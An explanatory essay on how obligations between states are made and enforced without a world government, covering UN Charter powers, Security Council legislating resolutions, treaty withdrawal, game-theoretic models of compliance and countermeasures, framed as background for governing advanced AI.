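# Enforcing international obligations without a world government, and what it means for governing advanced AI

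## What does it mean to enforce an obligation between states?

International law is the system of rules that governs relations among states and, increasingly, their dealings with international organisations, companies and individuals. It covers subjects such as trade, war, the oceans, diplomacy and arms control. States write most of these rules themselves, and no world government can compel them to obey. Scott (2010), in *International Law in World Politics*, names two institutions that most national legal systems have but the international system lacks: a legislature to make the law and a police force to enforce it. Enforcement between states therefore means action, by other states or by an organisation they have set up, that penalises a state for breaking an obligation or removes the benefit of doing so. An international institution to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would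 face the same problem, because it too would rest on promises among states.

### Sovereignty and consent

The gap follows from sovereignty. A sovereign state is constitutionally independent, so no outside authority can make law for it unless it agrees. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations (UN), makes "the sovereign equality of all its Members" the organisation's first principle. The same article bars the UN from intervening in a state's essentially domestic matters, except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows the Security Council to order sanctions or authorise force.

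A state owes duties under a treaty only if it has consented to that treaty, and collecting consent can take years. Negotiators agreed the text of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, but Scott notes that it became law only in 1994, once enough states had consented to it. A treaty can also allow its parties to leave. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences, but either could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had "jeopardized its supreme interests". President George W. Bush decided in 2001 to abandon the treaty. A state that withdraws on those terms is using a right the treaty grants, so it commits no breach for anyone to punish.

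A treaty binds its parties for as long as it is in force. The preamble to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs other treaties, recognizes both the principle of free consent and the rule *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". Article 26 requires states to perform in good faith every treaty that binds them, and Article 27 bars them from using their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

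### Where obligations come from

When two states bring a dispute to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, its judges apply treaties, custom and general principles of law, with earlier judgments and the writings of leading scholars as aids (ICJ, *The Court at a Glance*, 2023). Crawford points out in *Sources of International Law* that such a diffuse list is a sign of how decentralised international law-making is.

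Treaties are the main source of obligations between states today. According to Scott, states have negotiated about a hundred multilateral treaties a year since 1945. Custom is older and needs no signature. To prove a customary rule, a lawyer must show a general practice among states and evidence that states accept the practice as law, according to a guide from the Peace Palace Library in The Hague. The acceptance matters because states do many things out of habit. In Scott's example, if every foreign ministry happened to write on paper of the same colour, no state would break the law by switching. The rules on how to treat foreign diplomats, by contrast, grew out of protest and argument about what was lawful, and in 1961 states wrote much of that custom into a treaty.

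An organisation can also impose duties on its member states through binding decisions. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree "to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council", and under Article 103 their Charter duties prevail over any other treaty they have signed. These duties still rest on consent, but a state consents once, on joining, to decisions whose content it cannot know in advance.

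Soft law consists of written commitments that states adopt without making them legally binding. It includes declarations, codes of conduct and most UN General Assembly resolutions. Scott describes these resolutions as political decisions. They may indicate where the law is heading, but most lawyers do not count them as law. A state that ignores one may face political consequences, but it has not broken a legal duty.

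### What the UN's organs may do

Four parts of the UN system matter most for enforcement, and the Charter gives them very unequal powers.

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Once the Council determines under Article 39 that a situation threatens or breaches the peace, it can order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic ties. Under Article 42, it can escalate to military action. The Council has no troops of its own, so members supply them under Article 43 through agreements negotiated with the Council. Members also carry out the Council's decisions under Article 48.

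Article 27 sets the voting rule. Procedural decisions need any nine votes, while all other decisions need nine that include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This gives each of the five permanent members a veto, so a single "no" from one of them defeats a resolution that the other fourteen members support. In 1986, for example, a majority of the Council backed a draft condemning the American bombing of Libya, but the United States and the United Kingdom vetoed it. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council acts under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, or under one paragraph on regional bodies. The duty does not apply under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. The other members cannot remove the veto on their own, because a Charter amendment needs ratification by two thirds of all members, including all five permanent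 ones. States did enlarge the Council from eleven seats to fifteen in 1965, which suggests that reform is possible when it preserves the five permanent members' power.

Every member has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope, but on most matters it can only make recommendations, and it may not make them on a dispute the Security Council is dealing with unless the Council asks. It can, however, set the UN's budget and decide each member's share. Under Article 19, a state that falls two full years behind on its payments loses its vote in the Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. This sanction is small, but it does not require a Security Council vote.

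The International Court of Justice (ICJ) settles legal disputes between states and gives advisory opinions to UN organs and agencies. Every UN member is automatically a party to the Court's Statute, but the Court can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have also accepted its jurisdiction. In Article 94 of the UN Charter, members promise to comply with the Court's judgments in their own cases. If a state does not comply, the winning side may turn to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary".

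Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization, are separate bodies with their own founding treaties and members. Agreements under the UN Charter connect them to the UN, which coordinates them through consultation and recommendation. Each agency's founding treaty determines what it may require of a state.

### Can there be law without a sovereign?

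Critics have long doubted whether rules with so little force behind them count as law. The English jurist John Austin made the classic case for this doubt in 1832. He defined law as a command that a sovereign backs with the threat of a sanction. Raponi explains in *Is Coercion Necessary for Law?* that Austin thought the sanction itself creates the obligation, so no one has a legal duty where no one can punish. States have no sovereign above them, so he classed the rules between them as "positive morality" rather than law.

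H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, attacked the premise in 1961. In a passage that Howse and Teitel quote in *Beyond Compliance*, he objects that Austin's theory confuses having an obligation with being likely to suffer for disobedience. A tax evader whom no one will ever catch faces no risk of punishment, yet a judge would still say that he owes the tax. If people inside a state can have a duty without facing a threat, the lack of a central threat cannot by itself prove that states owe one another nothing. Raponi reads Hart as showing only that sanctions are neither central to law nor sufficient for it. For the stronger claim that law can do without them, she turns to the philosopher Joseph Raz.

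Some defenders of international law accept Austin's premise that law needs coercion but argue that international law has it. The jurist Hans Kelsen found it in the wars and reprisals by which states punish each other. Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, answer that states punish each other only when it suits them for other reasons. Much of the record fits the realist account, which makes enforcement as Kelsen described it look haphazard.

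*Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) argues that international law is more like constitutional law than like the ordinary domestic law, such as the law of theft or contract, to which critics compare it. A state can enforce ordinary law against the people under it, but international and constitutional law both bind the state itself, which has no authority above it. The US Supreme Court has no army or budget with which to coerce a president, and James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, feared that written limits on power would be "parchment barriers". Yet popular presidents leave office at the end of their second term, and populous US states accept having no more senators than small ones. Austin was consistent and classed constitutional law, like international law, as positive morality. Anyone who does count constitutional law as law can't deny that status to treaties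 on the ground that no higher authority enforces them.

Constitutional law has some of the same weaknesses as international law. Goldsmith and Levinson observe that the Supreme Court has seldom opposed a united national majority, and that many constitutional rules forbid only what powerful politicians had little wish to do. They use game theory to explain the remaining compliance, arguing that rivals keep to limits because each gains over time from the other's restraint. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, objects that such a theory may explain why states comply but cannot settle whether the rules are law. The objection is sound, but it matters less for enforcement than for philosophy. A government weighing an arms treaty wants to know what will happen if the other side cheats, and it cannot learn that from whether the treaty counts as law.

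Madison's remedy was to give each branch of government a motive to resist the others, so that enforcement came from inside the system. States rely on something similar when they use countermeasures or outcasting. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that a wronged state uses to press the wrongdoer to comply. Outcasting denies a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation.

### Compliance, effectiveness and enforcement

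Compliance is behaviour that matches what an obligation requires, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the obligation causes, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose ten states with 80 missiles each sign a treaty that limits each of them to 100. All ten comply from the first day, but the treaty has changed nothing. If the limit were 20 instead and every state cut its stock to 30, all ten would be in breach, yet 500 missiles would be gone. The treaty would have caused that reduction only if the states would otherwise have kept the missiles, and not if they were about to scrap them as obsolete. Neither case involves enforcement, which would begin if, say, nine of the states cut off trade with a tenth that refused to reduce its stock.

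Real treaties often resemble the version with the limit of 100. Goldsmith and Levinson note that many parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mine Ban Treaty neither want the banned weapons nor have the means to develop them. Realists suspect that most treaties, especially those with many parties, require little that states would not do anyway. High compliance is therefore weak evidence that a treaty works.

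A count of compliance is also weak evidence about enforcement. Howse and Teitel point out that, within countries, people widely break drug and tax laws despite heavy penalties, and widely obey seatbelt laws that the police barely monitor. Their larger complaint is that counting compliance treats the meaning of a rule as settled, when the parties may be arguing about it. It also misses effects outside the rule's direct reach, as when companies adopt an international standard in their contracts before any government has applied it to them.

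### From rule to response

Enforcement is the last of four steps. Someone has to make the rule, detect a possible breach, decide whether it is one, and respond. In the missile treaty with the limit of 20, the ten states make the rule when they ratify. An inspector then counts 35 missiles at a base. The owner replies that 15 of them are training dummies, which the treaty does not cover, and someone must decide whether that is right. If it is not, the other nine states must decide how to respond. The steps depend on one another. Sanctions cannot deter a state from keeping missiles that no one can find, and an inspector's evidence settles little if the parties have no agreed way to judge it.

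Inside a state, a legislature makes the rules, police detect breaches, courts judge them and an executive responds. The UN Charter covers these tasks unevenly. Rules between states come mostly from treaties, and so from consent. Article 34 lets the Security Council investigate disputes that might endanger peace, but the Charter creates no standing inspectorate, so a treaty that needs verification (the gathering of evidence on whether a party is keeping the agreement) has to provide its own. The ICJ can decide whether a state has broken its word if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The Council can act without that acceptance, but under Article 39 it decides whether there is a threat to the peace, and a state can break a treaty without threatening the peace. Any of the five permanent members can then veto the Council's response, and one of them may be the state in breach.

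## How do the UN and its agencies create binding obligations?

States in the UN system take on binding obligations by individually ratifying treaties, by accepting Security Council decisions that apply to every member, or by letting a technical body set rules that bind members without a new ratification. These routes differ in when a state consents and how much it knows about the rule when it does.

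### Treaties

A treaty begins as a negotiation among delegates. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can act for their states without proof of authority. Other delegates normally carry a document called "full powers" as proof. When the talks end, the delegates adopt a text. At a conference, this requires a two-thirds vote by default, though many UN negotiations aim for consensus, meaning that no state formally objects.

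Adopting a treaty settles its wording but does not bind any state, and for most large treaties, neither does signing it. A state takes on the full obligations when it ratifies, formally telling the other parties that it consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, until it makes clear that it will not join. The United States freed itself from this duty in May 2002, when it told the UN that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, whose statute it had signed in 2000.

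The treaty then has to enter into force, and each treaty sets its own conditions for that. The Vienna Convention needed 35 ratifications, and it entered into force in January 1980, more than ten years after states adopted it in May 1969. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needed ratification by the United Kingdom, the United States, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, but it entered into force only 20 months after it opened for signature in July 1968. Requiring particular states to ratify protects the rest from binding themselves while a key rival stays out, but it also lets any one of the named states hold up the treaty for everybody.

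A state can ratify a treaty without accepting all of it by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other parties may object, but by default a party that stays silent for twelve months is treated as having accepted the reservation.

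Reservations can remove the means of enforcing a rule while leaving the rule in place. When the United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, it reserved the right to refuse any case brought against it under the convention at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Yugoslavia sued in 1999 over NATO's bombing campaign, but the reservation meant that the Court had no jurisdiction under the convention. The United States still had a duty not to commit genocide, but Yugoslavia could not use the convention to get a ruling on whether the United States had breached that duty. Negotiators who want the same terms for everyone can ban reservations, as they did in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

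### Security Council decisions

Security Council decisions bind every UN member without ratification because Article 25 of the Charter already commits members to carry them out. A resolution can also contain provisions that are not decisions. A provision is usually binding if the Council "decides" that states shall do something, but normally not if it "calls upon" them to do it.

Under Article 103, Charter duties prevail over other treaties, a rule the ICJ applied in a case Libya brought in 1992. The United Kingdom and the United States were pressing Libya to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya asked the Court for interim protection, arguing that a 1971 convention on aircraft sabotage allowed it to try the suspects itself. Before the Court ruled, the Security Council adopted resolution 748, which required Libya to comply with the demands. The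 Court then refused the request because, in its preliminary view, the duty to obey the resolution overrode any right under the convention.

That decision concerned one state and one dispute. In *The Security Council as World Legislator*, Marschik (2005) argues that throughout the 1990s the Council acted only in response to particular conflicts, even when it set up tribunals, drew borders or administered territory. Resolution 1373 of 2001 broke with this pattern. *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions* applies the legal scholar Stefan Talmon's definition of international legislation to the resolution. Under that definition, international legislation imposes general and abstract duties, which cover an indefinite number of cases and usually have no end date.

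The Security Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The meeting lasted three minutes, according to the UN's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The resolution obliged all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. It also set up a committee of Council members to monitor progress and called on states to report to it within 90 days. Some of these duties came from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified by then. The Council imposed them on all UN members at once, though it only "called upon" states to join the convention.

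In April 2004, the Security Council applied the same method to weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that stop non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials and control their export. The Council took longer this time, adopting the resolution about seven months after President Bush asked for one in September 2003. According to the United Nations record of the vote, Pakistan complained of "a long process of restricted consultations" among the five permanent members.

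The United Nations' *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent* summarises an open debate six days before the vote, at which other governments gave their views. South Africa called it unjust and unsustainable for the Council to enact global legislation that forced states to change their national laws. Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national legislatures, and argued that Article 25 made the resolution binding without reference to Chapter VII. India warned that the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Nambiar (2004) followed up in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, objecting to "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter had not envisaged and refusing to accept outside norms that conflicted with India's constitution or national interests.

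The sponsors answered mainly that the matter was urgent. The United Kingdom argued that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. France argued that the Council was setting goals while each state chose its own penalties and practical measures. Spain openly described the Council as legislating for the entire international community, and said it should therefore act by consensus. The Philippines accepted that the draft departed from how multilateral obligations are usually made, but thought the threat justified an exception.

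The most awkward objection came from Pakistan, which voted for the resolution after three revisions but still maintained that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" in its UN mission's published statement, *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004) reports that Pakistan also said a body of 15 states was not representative, and that the Council could not enforce the disarmament duties of its five permanent members because they held the veto. Pakistan had its own reasons to worry, since it had nuclear weapons and had just uncovered a smuggling network involving its own nationals, but its point about the veto still holds.

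The sponsors had a reasonable legal case, because Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not limit the Council to threats from a particular country. But the objections seem to have had a political effect. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, accepts that the resolutions bind states but denies that they show a general power to legislate, and finds that the Council has largely avoided such resolutions over the past decade. Wang attributes this to the lessons of resolution 1540 and to changes in world politics. Rivalry among the permanent members would be enough to block such resolutions even if every other state welcomed them. In April 2024, for example, Russia vetoed a draft that urged states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, although a treaty already bans placing them there.

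### Rules that bind without a new ratification

Technical bodies can set or update detailed standards under their founding treaties. Those standards bind each state that has joined the treaty unless the state actively refuses them.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has worked like this since the 1940s. Its council, which the member states elect, adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a standard takes effect unless a majority of all members disapprove. In March 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the council adopted a standard that required reinforced cockpit doors on large passenger aircraft from November 2003. A state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard must notify ICAO of how its own practice differs. On paper, states can easily avoid the rules by declaring such a difference, but over the high seas ICAO's rules of the air apply without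 exceptions.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar power over a short list of subjects, including quarantine. The main rules made under it are the International Health Regulations, which govern how states report and respond to disease outbreaks. The Regulations have 196 parties, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). WHO's members agreed amendments on 1 June 2024 in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. Ministers told the UK Parliament that WHO formally notified states of the amendments on 19 September 2024, which gave states ten months to reject them or enter reservations. The United Kingdom accepted all of them. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, reports that the United States and a few others rejected them. The amendments became binding on most other states on 19 September 2025.

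WHO members negotiated a separate Pandemic Agreement over much of the same period and adopted it in May 2025. They made it under a different article of WHO's constitution, so it binds only the states that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. A government that does nothing is therefore bound by the amended regulations but not by the agreement.

Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol go further, because a state cannot opt out of them while it remains a party. An adjustment tightens the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers. The parties try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The adjustment then binds every party, normally six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The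 parties used both methods in London in June 1990. Their adjustment replaced a planned 50% cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it took effect in March 1991. The amendment on new chemicals did not take effect until August 1992.

### Why General Assembly resolutions usually do not bind

In the United Nations Charter, members promised to carry out the Council's decisions but not the Assembly's recommendations, although the Assembly includes every member and so might seem the more natural legislature. This was deliberate. When states drafted the Charter in San Francisco in 1945, the Philippines proposed letting the Assembly enact international law with the Council's approval, and the other delegations rejected the idea by 26 votes to one.

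The rule of one vote per state helps explain why the General Assembly has little power to bind members. The 129 least populous members could form a two-thirds majority while representing less than a tenth of the world's people. Large states were unlikely to let such a majority make law for them, and small states would probably not have given up their equal votes. Apart from the budget, the Assembly can bind members only on a few internal matters, such as the admission of new members.

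General Assembly resolutions can still contribute to law. The Assembly can adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature, and a resolution with overwhelming support can help to prove that states accept a practice as law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ accepted that resolutions can provide such evidence. But it found that the Assembly's many resolutions condemning the weapons did not prove that international law banned them, partly because many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are also recommendations.

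### Speed, coverage and depth

| Rule | Text adopted | In force or applicable | Whom it bound at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (treaty) | May 1969 | January 1980 | States that had ratified |
| Montreal Protocol (treaty) | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 30 parties |
| Terrorist financing convention (treaty) | December 1999 | April 2002 | States that had ratified |
| Resolution 1373 (Security Council) | September 2001 | Same day | All UN members |
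| Resolution 1540 (Security Council) | April 2004 | Same day | All UN members |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | June 1990 | March 1991 | All parties to the protocol |
| Cockpit door standard (ICAO) | March 2002 | November 2003 | ICAO members, except those declaring a difference |
| Health Regulations amendments (WHO) | June 2024 | September 2025 | Most parties, except those rejecting them |

These dates leave out the drafting, which can take much longer. The UN's legal experts began work on the law of treaties in 1949, twenty years before states adopted the Vienna Convention. The differences are clearer when counted from the event that prompted each rule. After the attacks of September 2001, the Council legislated in 17 days, while ICAO's cockpit door rule began to apply after about 26 months. The amended health regulations entered into force more than five years after WHO declared COVID-19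 an emergency in January 2020.

Technical rule-making can take as long as a treaty. The health amendments and the original Montreal Protocol each took 15 to 16 months to go from agreed text to legal force. They differed more in coverage. The amendments took effect for nearly all of the regulations' parties at once, whereas the protocol started with about 30 parties and took two decades to reach every UN member.

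Within each route, rules vary in depth, meaning how much they make a state change what it would otherwise do. Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" laws but leaves each state to decide what those are. A treaty can be far more exact because its parties have negotiated and agreed to the details. A technical procedure can also impose large costs, as the Montreal Protocol's adjustments did, but only because the parties had first ratified a treaty that let a majority impose them.

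### Leaving

Like the exit clause in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Article X of the NPT lets a state withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are. Others can use that time to try to persuade it to stay, but the treaty does not empower them to refuse the withdrawal.

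North Korea has tried to withdraw under this clause twice. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, during a dispute over nuclear inspections, but suspended the announcement in June with one day of the notice period left. On 10 January 2003 it revived the old notice, blamed American hostility and claimed it had to wait only one more day. Many governments doubted that this met the three-month requirement. The other parties have never settled whether North Korea left lawfully, and at later meetings the chair held its nameplate himself to avoid a ruling. The dispute had little practical effect, because three months passed without the Council acting. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

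In resolution 1718, the Council then imposed its first sanctions over the test and ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and act in line with the duties of an NPT party. Those duties now rested on the UN Charter as well as the NPT, so withdrawal from the NPT no longer removed them. North Korea kept its weapons anyway. The episode suggests that the Council can make a treaty's duties binding regardless of withdrawal if the permanent members agree, but that doing so after a state has left may be too late to change its behavior.

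Several states have withdrawn from UN bodies and treaties more recently. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, and under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal does not normally allow it. But when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved a right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided that the country paid its dues for the current year. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and the United States treated it as complete on 22 January 2026, although WHO said the country still owed dues for 2024 and 2025. Argentina also announced in February 2025 that it would leave WHO. In July 2025 the United States gave notice that it would quit UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 2026.

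In January 2026 President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from 66 more organisations, 31 of them UN entities. The list included the UN's framework treaty on climate change, which requires a year's notice to leave. Many of the other UN entities are offices or programmes with no separate membership to renounce, so leaving them means withholding money and staff.

Arms treaties lost members too. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Each gave the required six months' notice. All five had complied with the ban for years and left when they came to think they might need the weapons.

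### Can a rule be demanding, universal and strongly enforced?

Diplomats often find that they can get only two of these three features: participation by every state, demanding rules and credible penalties. Each state can refuse to join, and it is more likely to refuse if the rules are demanding and a credible penalty makes it harder to accept them and then ignore them. Negotiators who want every state to join therefore have to satisfy the least willing one or exempt it.

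International arrangements often trade off wide membership against strict rules and strong enforcement. The European Union imposes detailed rules on its members, and its court can fine governments that disobey, but it has only 27 members, all of which chose to join. The International Health Regulations cover almost every state but carry no penalties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) places heavy obligations on most of its parties and has nearly universal membership, although India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. It achieved that membership by letting five states keep their nuclear weapons, and it leaves the punishment of serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where the same five hold vetoes.

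Resolution 1540 binds every UN member under Chapter VII, but its sponsors won support by letting each state decide the content of its own laws. The United Kingdom also assured the other members that any enforcement action would need a new Security Council decision.

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest exception. Every UN member has joined, the parties have agreed to phase out or cut nearly a hundred chemicals, and the treaty restricts trade in those chemicals with states outside it. The restrictions gave states that wanted to keep buying the chemicals a reason to join, which shows that a penalty need not drive states away from a treaty. One success does not show that treaties on other problems could combine universal membership, agreed cuts and penalties, particularly where states see the banned item as vital to their security.

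## Why would a state keep a promise that no one can force it to keep?

Governments usually do what their treaties require, even when no one can force them to. The American international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time. *Guest Post by Yon Lupu* quotes the line and asks whether countries follow the law because it is the law or would have behaved the same way without it. It is easy to explain why a government keeps a promise to do what it already wants to do, but harder to explain why it keeps one that it would gain by breaking, at least in the short term.

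Some scholars think that officials come to feel obliged to comply. Others think that governments weigh costs and benefits. Thompson (2009) calls this second group instrumentalists in *The rational enforcement of international law*. They have the harder task, because they have to explain why governments that care nothing for law as such comply with it.

### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

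In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman assumes that states are selfish and gives three reasons why they might comply anyway. They fear that others will stop complying in return (reciprocity) or impose some further punishment (retaliation), and they need to look trustworthy to find partners for later agreements (reputation). Suppose two neighbours agree to let each other's airlines land, and one then closes its airports to the other's planes. The wronged neighbour can close its own airports and cut off aid, while other countries may hesitate to sign aviation deals with the state that broke its word.

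Guzman thought reciprocity and retaliation work only in limited cases. Reciprocity fails when other states can't exclude the violator from the benefit, as with cleaner air, or when copying the breach would be absurd, since no government would credibly threaten to abuse its own citizens because another government abuses its people. Retaliation often does too much harm to the state that carries it out. He therefore explained compliance mostly by reputation, arguing that a state complies when doing so helps its reputation more than a breach would benefit it in other ways.

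On that reasoning, reputation is weakest where the stakes are highest, as in national security. It also does little to restrain a government whose reputation is already so bad that another breach would hardly hurt it, or one that would rather look tough than law-abiding. If other states can't tell whether a breach occurred, they have no clear reason to think worse of anyone. Guzman himself concluded that reputation works at the margin, "putting a thumb on the scale in favor of compliance".

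### A repeated game

A simple game shows how these motives depend on the future. Two states have an arms agreement, and each decides every year whether to comply. Each gets 3 points in a year when both comply and 1 when both cheat. A state that cheats alone gets 5, and its partner gets 0. If the game lasted only one year, each state would score higher by cheating whatever the other did, so both would cheat and get 1 point instead of 3.

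Now suppose that the game continues indefinitely, and that each state complies until the other cheats, then cheats for good. Let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state puts on next year compared with this year. An impatient government has a low d, and so does one that doubts the agreement will last. Compliance is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Compliance pays when

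3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A government therefore complies if it values next year at least half as much as this one. A bigger temptation requires a higher d. If cheating while the other state complied yielded 9, d would have to reach 0.75. Retaliation lowers the required d, to 0.4 if the wronged state could add a penalty that cut the cheater's later payoff from 1 to 0.

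This calculation assumes that the other side discovers the breach within a year. If cheating stays hidden for k years, the cheater receives 5 in each of those years before its payoff drops to 1, and compliance is worthwhile only if d to the power k is at least 0.5.

| Years that cheating stays hidden | Lowest d at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
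| 10 | 0.93 |

A government with a d of 0.8 would comply if it expected others to catch it after three years of cheating, but it would cheat if it expected them to take four. Inspectors with no power to punish can therefore strengthen an agreement by shortening the time that cheating goes unanswered. The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken as predictions, since nobody can directly measure a government's d or its payoffs.

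The model also assumes that states never make mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. Cooperation would then last 20 years on average before collapsing, even though no one had broken the rules. A shorter punishment does less damage after a false alarm, but it also deters less. One year of mutual cheating would not deter any state that discounts the future, because the cheater gains 2 now and loses 2 later. Two years would deter cheating if d were at least about 0.62.

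Permanent punishment has another weakness: it also hurts the victim. After a breach, both states get 1 a year instead of 3, so the victim gains by accepting if the cheater proposes a fresh start. A state that foresees this has little reason to fear the punishment. The threat is more credible if the wronged state profits from carrying it out. For example, the cheater might have to comply alone for a year, getting 0 while the other state gets 5, before cooperation resumes. A state that cheated would then gain 2 in the first year and lose 3 in the next, so it would do at least as well by complying if d is two thirds or more. The wronged state would have no reason to waive the penalty. Compensation between states can serve a similar purpose.

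### Who bears the cost of punishing?

When only two states are involved, it is obvious who has to respond to a breach, but when there are 150, each can leave the job to the others. This happens because all of them benefit when the rule holds, while only those that punish the violator bear the burden. Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma and adds a political risk that Guzman left out. A state that punishes another may say it is defending the law, but onlookers may see a powerful country pursuing its own interests and turn against it.

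Thompson models this with a possible violator, a powerful state that might punish it, and a third state that stands for the rest of the world. Suppose, for illustration, that the violator would lose 4 by complying and 6 if sanctioned. The powerful state would lose 5 from the breach. If it imposed sanctions, it would lose 3 in trade, plus 4 in goodwill if the third state objected. The powerful state will therefore impose sanctions if the third state supports them, since 3 is less than 5, but not if the third state objects, since 7 is more than 5. The violator anticipates this, so it complies if it expects the third state to support sanctions and breaks the rule otherwise. If the third state is only mildly reluctant, the powerful state may be able to win its support with a concession.

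Thompson concludes that Guzman was too pessimistic about punishment. An international institution can make other states more likely to support a punishment by clarifying the rule, reporting what happened and requiring the punishing state to explain its actions publicly. When the United States led the effort to drive Iraq out of Kuwait with the Security Council's backing, many other countries contributed money and equipment. A powerful state may also punish a breach without help if it gains enough from the rule, or if it fears that one unpunished breach will lead to others.

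He also warns against judging enforcement by visible sanctions. A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so the sanctions we see are mostly cases in which the threat failed. This is a fair point, but it makes his theory hard to test, because an absence of sanctions could mean either that the threat is working or that nobody is willing to punish. The model also gives little reason to expect enforcement against the most powerful state, because that would require someone strong enough to punish it.

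### Countermeasures

International law permits some forms of self-help and limits others. A state may respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as cutting aid or recalling its ambassador. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it may also suspend or end a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other side. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. In February 2019 it suspended its duties under a 1987 treaty with Moscow that banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, saying that Russia had deployed one. Russia denied the charge and suspended its own duties, and the treaty ended that August. By responding in kind, the United States freed itself from a limit it believed it alone was observing, but it did not restore the ban.

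A countermeasure goes further, because it would be unlawful if it did not respond to an earlier breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are not a treaty but are often cited by courts as evidence of customary international law. The wronged state must first ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to protect its rights. Its response must aim to make the wrongdoer comply, be proportionate to the injury, and stop once the wrongdoer complies. It must also be as reversible as possible, so that both states can resume their normal duties. It may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or breach the protection of diplomats.

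A response can differ from the breach and still be proportionate. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris. The United States prepared to halt Air France's flights between Paris and Los Angeles, and an arbitral tribunal found that this was not clearly disproportionate. In 1992, after Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The ICJ ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was still not a lawful countermeasure, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

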